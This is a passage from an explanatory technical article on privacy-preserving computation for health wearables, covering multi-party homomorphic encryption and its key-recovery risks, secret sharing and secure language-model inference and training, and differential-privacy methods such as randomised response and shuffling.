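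Fenbushi's *The Landscape of Multi-Party Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, an investor's overview, points out that splitting the key removes a single point of failure and requires fewer rounds of communication than other methods of joint computation. But if decryption needs every key holder, as in Kanpak and colleagues' system, one wearer whose device has a flat battery can block it. If decryption needs only ten of a thousand key holders, any ten can collude with the coordinator to decrypt individual records.

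### What the coordinator still sees

Encryption hides the content of a request but not the fact that someone sent it. Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server and treat the prompt's length, the running time and the encryption settings as public. A participant can disguise the length by padding short prompts, but this requires more computation.

The running time reveals little else, because an encrypted program cannot take shortcuts that depend on the data. It has to compute both branches of every decision and run every loop for its maximum number of steps, which is one reason encrypted programs are slow.

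The pattern of requests can be more revealing. A company that receives an encrypted heart trace from the same account at 3 a.m. every night can guess that the account's owner is worried. Apple's Enhanced Visual Search uses homomorphic encryption to identify landmarks in people's photos. To obscure the pattern of requests, the phone also sends decoy queries along with real ones, and a relay hides the phone's IP address.

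The coordinator also learns any decrypted total or trained model that participants share with it, along with whatever it can infer from that output.

### When a shared result reveals the key

With approximate schemes, sharing a decrypted result can reveal much more than intended. Li and Micciancio showed this in 2021 with an attack on CKKS that works even if the coordinator follows the protocol.

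In CKKS, the decrypted number still contains the error. Suppose the participant decrypts (27, 85) in the toy scheme and tells the coordinator that the result is 51. The coordinator computed that ciphertext, so it now knows that

85 − 27s = 51 (mod 101)

This gives 27s = 34. Modulo 101, dividing by 27 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 27 × 15 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. So s = 34 × 15 = 510, which is 5 modulo 101. The coordinator now has the secret key and can decrypt everything it has received under that key.

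Li and Micciancio recovered keys in the same way from widely used CKKS software. The earlier security proofs were correct, but they assumed an attacker who sees only ciphertexts, not decrypted results. Participants who keep their decrypted results private are safe from the attack, but it may work against a group of hospitals that decrypts a jointly trained model and sends it back to the coordinator.

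The standard fix is to add fresh noise to a result before sharing it. If the participant reports 44 instead of 51, the coordinator solves the equation and gets the wrong key, 9. The noise must be large enough to hide the scheme's own error, which makes the result less precise. Noise can also average out over many results, so the participant must limit how many she shares before changing the key. Schemes with exact arithmetic avoid the problem because they round the error away. A participant who reports only "1" reveals nothing about the error, provided the error never becomes large enough to change the answer.

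### Keeping ciphertexts for years

A participant can replace her key or move to a stronger scheme, but this protects only what she sends afterwards. The coordinator can still read the encrypted heart traces it has already stored if the old key leaks or the old scheme is broken.

Events in late 2026 made this more than a theoretical worry. On 30 November, Anthropic published an algorithm, found with AI, that attacks certain structured lattice problems with a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers some of whom Anthropic had briefed, confirms that the targets include some versions of Ring-LWE. For polynomials of degree n and structures with k components, the running time is roughly

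n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". As Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, records, Aaronson later added that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the exponential growth with k.

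The attack is far from practical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions, much more than the best earlier attacks need. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack has an advantage only at extremely large polynomial degrees. The standards use polynomials of degree 256 and gain strength by adding components.

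This reassurance doesn't carry over directly to homomorphic encryption. Fan and colleagues' scheme relies on Ring-LWE, which has a single component, and uses polynomials of degree 65,536. Both features bring it closer to the conditions that favour the attack. They don't make the attack feasible on their own, since Ryan notes that the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether it succeeds. CIRG estimated the resources the attack would need only for the standards, and left open whether improved versions will threaten other practical systems.

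Anthropic found no faster attack on mainstream lattice schemes for ordinary computers. But CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are lattice schemes, so the announcement gives no reason to think that lattice cryptography in general is broken. It does not mention homomorphic encryption, so it is not evidence that homomorphic encryption is secure. If the weaknesses turn out to affect the connection between participant and coordinator, an eavesdropper could collect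 the homomorphic ciphertexts but would still have to break them separately.

Participants can prepare by choosing larger security margins. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends settings that can withstand better attacks found with AI. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG similarly advises choosing the highest security level that an application can support.

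Designers of encrypted neural networks have the opposite incentive, because deep computations need a large modulus. A guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever explained that a larger modulus also requires a larger dimension, which slows everything down. At dimension 65,536, the usual security target allows a total modulus of about 1,750 bits, and You and colleagues stay within 1,747 in their bootstrapping benchmark. Fan and colleagues' settings add up to more than 2,100 bits at the same dimension, so their encryption probably falls short of that target even against attacks known before November.

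Unstructured lattices are a more cautious alternative. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence of their security. They need larger keys and more computation, a serious drawback for a technique that already takes more than 20 seconds on eight GPUs to process a short prompt.

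## Splitting data into secret shares

Secret sharing, like homomorphic encryption, lets a coordinator compute on readings it cannot see. A wearer's device can split each number into two random-looking parts, called shares, and send them to two different servers. Neither server can read the number, but together they can compute on it. This is a form of secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from data that none of them sees in full.

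This example again uses numbers modulo 101. To share a 7, the device draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 45, and sends it to server A. It sends 63 to server B, because 45 + 63 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. It shares a 5 in the same way, sending 90 to A and 16 to B. To add the two numbers, each server adds its own shares, without exchanging any messages with the other. A gets 135, which is 34 modulo 101, and B gets 79. The wearer adds 34 and 79 and gets 113, which is 12 modulo 101.

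A learns nothing about the 7 from its share of 45. If the secret were 0, B would hold 56, and if it were 50, B would hold 5. Every possible secret matches exactly one value of B's share, and the device drew the 45 without regard to the secret. B learns nothing from its own share either, because 7 minus a random number is also random.

No amount of computing power changes this, so the lattice attacks of late 2026 do not threaten a stored share. The connections are more vulnerable, because an eavesdropper who recorded the traffic to both servers and later broke the encryption on both links could add the shares together as easily as the wearer can.

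### Multiplying shared numbers

Multiplication is harder because the product (45 + 63) × (90 + 16) includes 45 × 16 and 63 × 90, and neither server holds both factors of either term. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, each split into secret shares between the servers in advance. Let a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12.

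The servers subtract their shares of a from their shares of 7, tell each other the results and add them. This is called opening a value, and here it gives 7 − 3 = 4. They open 5 − 4 = 1 in the same way. Then they compute

12 + 4×4 + 1×3 + 4×1 = 35

This works because 7 × 5 = (3 + 4) × (4 + 1). Both servers know the opened 4 and 1, so only additions and multiplications by known numbers remain, and each server can do those on its own shares:

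| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 45 | 63 | 7 |
| y | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| b | 20 | 85 | 4 |
| c | 70 | 43 | 12 |
| x − a | 96 | 9 | 4 |
| y − b | 70 | 32 | 1 |
| x × y | 2 | 33 | 35 |

Only A adds the final 4×1, so that it counts once.

The servers learn nothing from the opened 4 and 1 as long as they use each triple only once. If they masked the wearer's next reading, 9, with the same 3, they would open 6 and learn that the reading had risen by 2. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) therefore uses a new mask for every value in a network.

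In many fast systems, a dealer makes the triples. It never receives any data, but it could help a server read some. If it told A that a was 3, A could add 3 to the opened 4 and recover the 7. The servers can also make the triples between themselves with cryptographic protocols, which takes longer. Both methods can run before the data arrives, and papers often leave this preparation out of their timings.

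### Comparisons and activation functions

A network also has to compare numbers. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers from 51 to 100 can stand for −50 to −1. If A holds 45, the secret could then be 7, with 63 at B, or −7, with 49 at B, so A cannot tell the sign without B's help.

In the older method, the servers convert their shares into shares of single bits and add them up as in long addition. The servers must send a message each time they combine two secret bits, and a carry may have to pass through 64 positions.

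Function secret sharing replaces most of these messages with work done in advance. In a toy version, the dealer draws a random mask r and writes a table with an entry for every z from 0 to 100. The entry is 1 if z − r is zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. The dealer splits each entry into two random-looking shares and gives one to each server. The servers then reveal x + r and look up that entry in their tables, which gives them shares of the answer.

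For 64-bit numbers such a table would be impossibly long, so real systems compress it into a key of about a kilobyte. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same network in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*. Each server sent 13.2 MB per prediction with the bit method and 0.505 MB with function secret sharing.

### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

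A garbled circuit is another way to compute comparisons. It scrambles a whole computation so that one party can run it without understanding what it is processing:

1. Server A writes the function as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND. For each wire it picks two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1.
2. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys, and shuffles the results.
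3. It sends B the scrambled gates and the keys for A's own input bits.
4. B obtains one key for each of its own input bits by oblivious transfer, so A does not learn which.
5. B now has one key per input wire, so it can decrypt exactly one entry per gate. It works through the circuit to the end, where a list from A translates the last keys into bits.

B works with keys throughout, without knowing which bits they represent. The number of messages does not grow with the depth of the circuit, which helps on slow connections, but A must send encrypted entries for a great many gates and prepare a new circuit for every run. The Chameleon system, described in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), therefore uses garbled circuits only for the activations and computes the other layers on shares.

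Oblivious transfer can also produce the shared products needed for triples. Suppose A holds a bit p, B holds a bit q, and they want shares of their product. A draws a random bit r and offers B a choice of r or r + p, modulo 2. B takes the first if q is 0 and the second if q is 1, so it receives r + pq. This value and A's r are shares of pq. *SecureRouter* (2026) instead uses oblivious transfer to fetch the parameters of one of several models without revealing which one.

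### One layer, step by step

Consider a neuron with the public weights 2 and −3 and the inputs 7 and 5. Its weighted sum is 14 − 15 = −1, so ReLU should return 0. On shares, this works as follows:

1. A computes 2×45 − 3×90 = −180, which is 22 modulo 101. B computes 2×63 − 3×16 = 78. Together these make 100, which stands for −1.
2. The dealer's mask is r = 30, shared as 11 and 19. A sends 22 + 11 = 33 and B sends 78 + 19 = 97, so both learn that the masked value is 29.
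3. Both look up entry 29 in their tables. A finds 64 and B finds 37, which add up to 0 because 29 − 30 is negative.
4. They use a triple to multiply this shared 0 by the shared −1. Each now holds a share of 0, ready for the next layer.

The neuron's zero output stays hidden from both servers. In a real network, the servers process all the neurons of a layer together, so one message carries thousands of masked values. If the weights are secret too, step 1 also needs triples.

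Pentyala and colleagues built a network that predicts how strongly a secret drug candidate binds to a known protein. Each prediction takes about 2.6 million multiplications by public weights and 12,624 comparisons, but only the comparisons require the machines to exchange messages. In a competition, the network ran on two machines with one H100 GPU each and averaged 8.1 to 9.2 milliseconds per prediction. It classified as accurately on secret shares as on unprotected data.

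The average time per prediction understates the wait for a result, because the servers processed 64 predictions at a time and each batch took more than half a second. It also excludes the dealer's preparation time. In Pentyala and colleagues' own tests, the dealer needed 78 seconds to prepare for 512 predictions, which the servers then computed in about 5 seconds.

### Training on shares

Mohassel and Zhang's SecureML (2017) established the two-server design for machine learning. Data owners split their records between two servers that train linear regression, logistic regression or a neural network, according to *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025). *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) notes that SecureML handled only simple networks. Knott and colleagues' *CrypTen* (2021) made such methods available in software that resembles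 ordinary machine-learning tools and runs on graphics processors.

Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, used CrypTen to help hospitals choose partners for combining data. Two hospitals jointly train a small classifier to tell their patients' records apart, without seeing each other's data. If the classifier does this poorly, the records are similar and probably worth combining. In simulations with data from 12 US hospitals, the classifier's scores had a correlation of more than 90% with those from unprotected data.

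Language models are much more demanding. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, adapted RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, by training a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. One party owned the examples and the other owned the adapter, and a dealer supplied the triples. The fast connection in their tests carried 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and the slow one 200 megabits with a delay of 40:

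| Task | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, on shares | Hours, fast connection | Hours, slow connection | Data per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.7% | 86.4% | 2.5 | 27.7 | 3.9 TB |
| News topics (AG News) | 87.6% | 87.0% | 6.1 | 68.1 | 10.7 TB |
| Logical inference (RTE) | 66.5% | 65.0% | 6.5 | 68.4 | 11.4 TB |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 92.0% | 90.3% | 11.8 | 126.2 | 20.5 TB |

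The accuracy is impressive, but the training sets had only 16 examples per category. For the film reviews, each party handled 3.9 terabytes of traffic to train on 32 sentences, and the dealer's preparation adds about a quarter to that.

Training is also more sensitive to errors than prediction. The servers compute on scaled whole numbers, as in CKKS, and after each multiplication, each server drops the surplus digits from its own share. This saves sending a message but occasionally gives a result that is far off. Such an error spoils only one prediction, but in training it can distort every later update. VeilTune computes a secret bit that is 0 when an update looks implausibly large and multiplies the update by it, so a corrupted step changes nothing and neither party learns that it happened.

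On Yelp, the system discarded about half the steps. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to these discarded steps, but leaving the same steps out of ordinary training changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, which explains little of the 1.7 points lost on Yelp. With only three runs per task, some of the gap may be due to chance.

Updates can be made faster by avoiding gradient calculations. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) tries out small changes to the prompt instead, which cut the time for one update over a slow connection from 7,286.6 seconds to 211.3. But it needs many more trials, and Xie and colleagues put its complete run on the film reviews at 8.8 hours on a fast connection and different hardware.

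SecP-Tuning also shows the model's predictions to the data owner, and Xie and colleagues found that this lets the data owner copy the adapter. In another system, which reveals the model's internal values, one batch of 32 examples was enough to make a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of film reviews. VeilTune reveals no secret-shared values until training ends, when the adapter's owner receives the finished adapter. VeilTune's security proof doesn't cover what that adapter reveals about the examples.

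### Running language models on shares

The distance between the servers matters as much as the method. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, compared methods on BERT-Base with a single input of 128 tokens. For "nearby" servers they assumed a delay of 0.02 milliseconds and 1 GB per second, and for "distant" ones 70 milliseconds and 70 MB per second:

| Method | Nearby | Nearby, with preparation | Distant | Distant, with preparation |
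|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function secret sharing | 2.3 s | 24 s | 47 s | 301 s |
| Bit-by-bit comparison | 8.2 s | 9.1 s | 232 s | 243 s |
| Homomorphic encryption | 149 s | 149 s | 149 s | 149 s |

They estimated part of the time for homomorphic encryption, and estimated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. The last row is out of date, since You and colleagues ran the same model under homomorphic encryption in 15.0 seconds on one H100. A faster processor would only slightly reduce the 47 seconds in the first row, which are mostly spent waiting for messages. Homomorphic encryption may therefore now be faster for a single request between distant servers.

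Secret sharing is well suited to processing requests in batches. With 128 requests at once over a long-distance link carrying 1 GB per second, the bit-by-bit method averaged about 7 seconds per request, including preparation.

For larger models, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems. Three of them, SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee, show what it takes to produce one token with a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters:

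| System | Parties | Time per token | Data sent per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | two and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB |
| PUMA | three | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | two, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

These figures measure different things. SIGMA's figures leave out the preparation, which produces 255 to 419 GB of keys for every token. PUMA's cover only the second token, after the system has processed the prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for PUMA. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems allows a direct comparison.

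The largest model that any of the audited systems has run with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. For a model with 70 billion, Das and colleagues estimate that the fastest approach would take about two minutes per token and need 1.4 TB of keys. Ma and colleagues have since made SIGMA's keys 20 to 24% smaller, but a model of that size would still need more than 1 TB.

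### Keeping the servers apart

This protection depends on the servers not pooling their shares. If A and B do pool them, they recover the 7 immediately, and the wearer cannot tell. The simulation proofs for these protocols cover only what one server sees. A promise not to collude also doesn't make a server trustworthy in general. As *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) puts it, non-collusion means only that the parties "are not working together in order to cheat".

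Designers usually argue that the servers won't collude because collusion would be against their operators' interests. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition system, assumes two competing cloud providers and argues that a provider that colluded would give its rival damaging evidence. *P²RAG* (2026) argues that collusion may be illegal or too expensive, and that separate attackers who break into the two servers may have no chance to coordinate. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) also relies on competition, but concedes that two non-colluding servers are "perhaps unrealistic in many domains".

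Rivalry between the two companies is a reasonable defence against a voluntary deal to combine their shares. It offers less protection if a court orders both companies to hand over their shares, or if one company buys the other. The servers would have to stay independent for as long as the data is sensitive, since they may keep the shares for years.

Independence between servers also conflicts with speed. Huang and colleagues consider servers at a single site less realistic because it is hard to guarantee that they will not collude, especially if one provider controls them all. But the two tables with connection speeds show that the best timings come from servers with a fast connection. A buyer should therefore ask whether the advertised speed was measured between the organisations that will run the servers.

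More servers can make collusion harder. If the device splits a number into four shares that add up to it, all four servers must cooperate to read it. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four roughly quadrupled the computing time of a small neural network, even without network delays. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested inference with 11 to 63 parties, but few applications have that many independent organisations willing to take part.

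Deployed products divide trust in different ways. *P²RAG* gives two examples, neither of which trains a model. Signal's account-recovery service uses protected hardware from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one maker's chips does not expose everything. Coinbase's wallet service divides the work between its own server and the customer's device. For machine learning, *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2018) mentions that researchers used Sharemind, a commercial secret-sharing product from Cybernetica, for principal component analysis, which condenses data into fewer features.

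The Coinbase arrangement appeals to participants because nobody can read their data without their own device's help. The hospitals in Fuentes and colleagues' work and the data owner in VeilTune have the same advantage. But the participant's device must do half the work and stay online. For Pentyala and colleagues' small network, the device would send about half a megabyte per prediction and need more than 10 MB of keys from a dealer that does not collude with the other server. A phone could handle that, but not the terabytes that VeilTune exchanges.

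### Protection against servers that cheat

A server can also break the protocol on its own. If A adds 10 to its share of the sum, the wearer gets 22 instead of 12 and cannot tell that the result is wrong. A server may also learn something about the data by altering a value and watching how the outcome changes.

The standard defence attaches a check to every value. Suppose the dealer picks a secret number, 8, and shares 8 × 7 = 56 alongside the 7. A server that changes the 7 to an 8 must also change the 56 to 64. Without the secret number, it has to guess how much to change the check, and with numbers modulo 101 it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly. Real systems use far larger numbers.

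Every value now takes twice the space, and the servers need extra triples to keep the checks correct through each multiplication. Most designers avoid this overhead. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only four protect against malicious ones.

These checks do not protect against servers that pool their shares. *Silent Guardians* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard. All the servers jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Servers that collude can still read the data, but they cannot alter the result undetected.

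## Adding random noise before sending

A wearer's device can protect an answer by changing it at random before sending it. Secret sharing relies on servers keeping their shares apart, and encryption relies on a key staying secret, but with random noise there is no secret that would let the coordinator undo the change, however powerful its computers become. The drawback is that the coordinator must work with inaccurate answers. How inaccurate they need to be depends on how much each participant sends, how often, and whether anyone else can be trusted to handle the answers first.

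### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Suppose a health survey covers 10,000 wearers, of whom 1,000 have a heart condition. An exact count can reveal one person's answer by subtraction, as with the runners' total, so the surveyor could publish a slightly inaccurate count. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an update of a 2006 paper, shows how inaccurate the count must be to protect individual answers.

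Their definition compares datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can make any output at most about 10% more likely when ε = 0.1, and up to three times as likely when ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The noise depends on the sensitivity s, the most that one person's record can change the result. For a count, s is 1. For a sum of heart rates between 40 and 120, it is 80. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number y with a probability density proportional to

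e^(−ε|y|/s)

Small errors are the most likely, and the standard deviation of the error is √2 × s/ε. One person can shift the true result by at most s, which changes the probability density of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With ε = ln 3, the published count is typically off by about 1.3 people, whether the survey covers ten thousand people or ten million.

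The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, and further computation on the output can't weaken it. Unlike k-anonymity, it also limits the privacy loss when releases overlap. If two hospitals that share some patients each publish results at ε, the combined loss for a shared patient is at most 2ε.

### Conclusions about people who did not take part

Differential privacy doesn't prevent an attacker from using facts about a population to draw conclusions about a person. In Dwork and colleagues' example, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A study then shows that smokers often have lung disease, so the attacker concludes that Alice is at risk. The attacker would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not taken part in the study.

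Wang, Han and Fu (2012), in *Randomization Resilient To Sensitive Reconstruction*, object that such a conclusion can come close to certainty. They imagine a table that shows everyone's age and sex but randomises their disease, which is one of ten. Each record keeps the true disease with probability ½ and otherwise shows one of the other nine. If all the 30-year-old men have the same disease, about half their records will show it and about 6% will show each of the others. With enough records, anyone can calculate that the true share is 100% and so infer that Bob, a 30-year-old man, has that disease.

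The attacker could have learned this from the other men's records without Bob's, so the example doesn't contradict the guarantee, but Bob's illness is no longer secret. Adding noise to one sensitive attribute leaves the same weakness as k-anonymity if the quasi-identifiers stay readable and everyone in a group has the same illness.

### Randomised response

In the survey, a trusted party saw all the true answers and added noise to the total. This is the central version of differential privacy, which gives no protection from the party that adds the noise. In the local version, each participant adds noise before sending anything. For any two values v and v′ that she might hold, and any report y, her randomising procedure R must satisfy

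Pr[R(v) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(v′) = y]

Microsoft's *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) describes this as a type of plausible deniability.

The oldest such procedure is randomised response, which social scientists have used since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Suppose each of the 10,000 devices reports whether its wearer has a heart condition, giving the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer with probability ¼. A "yes" is three times as likely from a wearer with the condition as from one without it, so ε = ln 3.

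If 10% of wearers have the condition, the coordinator receives about 750 true yeses and 2,250 false ones. Someone who reports "yes" therefore has only a 25% chance of having the condition. In general, if the true share is p, the observed share of yeses is on average

¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

The coordinator can reverse this and estimate p as

(observed − ¼) / ½

With 30% observed, that gives 10%. The random answers make the estimate vary, with a standard error of

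√(3/16 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ½ ≈ 0.0087

or 0.87 percentage points. A trusted curator using the Laplace mechanism at the same ε would have an error of only about 0.013 points, which is 67 times smaller.

### The square-root-of-n gap

The gap widens as more people take part. A curator adds noise once, however many people there are. In the local version, n people each add their own noise, and although much of it cancels out, the error in the total still grows with √n. From a formula in *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (2024), the expected squared error in the number of yeses is

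n × e^ε / (e^ε − 1)²

for randomised response, compared with 2/ε² for central Laplace noise. At ε = ln 3:

| Participants | Error in count, local | Error in count, central | Error in share, local | Error in share, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87 people | 1.3 people | 0.87 points | 0.013 points |
| 1,000,000 | 866 people | 1.3 people | 0.087 points | 0.00013 points |

The coordinator cannot close the gap with a better calculation. *General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation* (2023) proves that any local method whose estimates are right on average has a variance at least as large as the sum of the variances of n separate private randomisers, one for each participant. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) derives lower bounds on the error of an estimated mean for both versions. Ordinary Laplace noise comes within a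 logarithmic factor of these bounds, so a more sophisticated kind of noise would bring little improvement.

The 67-fold difference overstates how much accuracy a pollster would lose. If the 10,000 wearers are a random sample of a larger population, the estimate already has a sampling error of 0.30 points without noise. Randomised response raises the total error to 0.92 points, about three times as much, which the pollster could offset with roughly nine times as many participants. The loss is smaller at higher ε. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) reports that at ε = 2 or more, its confidence intervals were nearly as good as a standard non-private interval.

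If only ten of the 10,000 wearers had the condition, however, an error of 87 people would hide them completely. Local noise is therefore much better suited to learning which emojis are popular than to finding a rare heart defect. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Cormode, Maddock and Maple, 2021) concludes from extensive benchmarks that well-chosen methods find frequent items very effectively when there are millions of users.

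### Noise on whole records

Training a classifier usually takes complete records, which need far more noise than a single answer. A heart-rate trace, for example, might have 100 readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a wearer sends just one reading with Laplace noise at ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3, which is already more than the reading's whole range. Averaging over 10,000 wearers reduces the error to 0.013.

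If she sends the whole trace at the same ε, all 100 readings could differ from someone else's, so the sensitivity is 100 and every reading gets noise with a standard deviation of about 129. Even the average over 10,000 wearers is off by 1.3, which makes it useless. A trusted curator often avoids this problem. Dwork and colleagues show that a table of counts has a sensitivity of 1 however many categories it has, because each person falls into only one.

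If each wearer instead sends one reading chosen at random, about 100 wearers report on each position in the trace, and the error in each average falls to 0.13. But the coordinator then has 100 separate averages and no complete trace, while a classifier has to learn how readings relate to one another. This is part of the appeal of multiplying a record by a secret matrix, which mixes the readings without obscuring them with noise.

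Designers can also apply ε = ln 3 to each reading separately. This adds modest noise, but the guarantee for the whole trace is then ε = 110, which offers practically no protection. Successive heartbeats are so similar that the coordinator can predict each reading from its neighbours and filter out much of the noise. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, warn that noise on each event may not protect a user who contributes many correlated events.

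### Repeated reports

The same problem arises when a participant answers one question many times. If a wearer's device draws fresh noise every day for a week, the total ε is up to 7 × ln 3, or 7.7. The coordinator can take the majority of the answers, which is right 93% of the time after seven days and 98% of the time after 15.

A device can prevent this by drawing the noise once and repeating the same noisy answer. LinkedIn does something similar in its central system for marketers, where the same query on the same day always returns the same result, according to the blogger Ted in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Repeating an answer works for facts that rarely change. If a wearer's answer depends on her current heart rate, the device must keep drawing new noise. Once it has used up its total ε, it must either stop reporting or continue with a weaker guarantee.

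### Shuffling

Participants can get some of the accuracy of the central version without giving anyone their true answers. They send their noisy reports through a shuffler, a server that strips identifiers and mixes the reports. In the survey, the coordinator then sees only about 3,000 yeses and 7,000 noes. Because the devices answer at random, the number of yeses varies by about 43 from one survey to the next. A change in one wearer's answer shifts that number by at most one, which is very hard to notice.

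Cryptographers call this effect privacy amplification. The guarantee for the shuffled batch has a much smaller ε than each report alone, usually with a small extra allowance δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Privacy can improve greatly when the collector sees only reports from a crowd, as in Google's search for new words typed on its Gboard keyboard. Ted lists a local ε of 10 for each word, which corresponds to a central ε of 0.32 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Each user contributes up to 60 words in 60 days, so a person's total ε can be much higher.

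The smaller ε holds only if the shuffler doesn't collude with the coordinator. If they collude, or if one company runs both, the coordinator can link each report to its sender and only the local guarantee remains. Secret shares on two servers have the same weakness, but collusion there reveals the exact reading rather than a noisy one. The other participants must also be real, because the coordinator can subtract the reports of fake ones, as with a secure sum.

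Other designs change who or what must be trusted. *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* studies settings where participants trust some of the others, and its method has significantly smaller errors than randomised response. *Improving Utility of Differentially Private Mechanisms through Cryptography-based Technologies* (2020) surveys ways to replace the trusted curator with cryptography.

### Noise on text

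Local noise is hard to apply to words because there are so many possible words. Suppose a device keeps each word of a message with probability ½ and otherwise replaces it with a different one chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The true word is 49,999 times as likely to appear as any given wrong word, so ε is ln 49,999, or about 10.8, per word. For Mira's message to the health chatbot, which has about 40 words, the total ε is over 400, even though about half the words have been replaced. At ε = ln 3 per word, the device would keep only about one word in 17,000.

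A gentler method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar meanings. The device adds noise to a word's embedding and sends the word nearest to the result, so "cello" might become "violin". The text stays more readable, but the guarantee is weaker because the factor e^ε becomes e^(ε × distance), where distance is measured between the embeddings of the two words being compared. The coordinator can hardly tell whether Mira plays the cello or the violin, but may easily tell that she plays an instrument. Sending noisy embeddings of whole sentences avoids replacing single words, but each embedding has hundreds of numbers, so it has the same problem as the heart-rate trace.

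Apple avoids the difficulty by not collecting the text. In April 2025, it explained how it learns what people ask for in Genmoji, its emoji generator. It asks randomly chosen devices whether a particular fragment of a prompt has been used on them. Devices sometimes answer at random, and Apple sets the rate of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

For emails, Apple writes artificial messages with a language model and sends their embeddings to devices that have opted in. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports, with noise, which artificial message is the closest. The messages chosen most often can then serve as training data. Reporting a choice from a list requires much less noise than sending a whole email. However, Apple learns only about topics and styles that its artificial messages already cover, though it can add variations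 of the popular ones and repeat the process. Apple didn't publish the ε for either method.

Such statistics cannot replace the text itself. In the same post, Apple stated that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that Apple began asking users in September 2026 to share data for those models, through an option called "Share Audio and Text". In *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, Tsai (2026) quotes a report that staff may listen to recordings after anonymisation, so people who opt in rely on a different and probably weaker kind of protection than added noise.

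### Local noise in products

Google's RAPPOR, an early large deployment, collected facts such as homepage settings from the Chrome browser, partly to detect malware. As Khavkin and Toch describe it, the browser converted each value into a string of bits and applied randomised response to the bits. Google retired RAPPOR in 2021.

Apple has used local noise on hundreds of millions of devices. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains how a phone reports an emoji with ε = 4:

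1. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each of these assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions.
2. It writes a list of 1,024 entries, with +1 at the emoji's position and −1 everywhere else.
3. It flips the sign of each entry with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), or about 12%.
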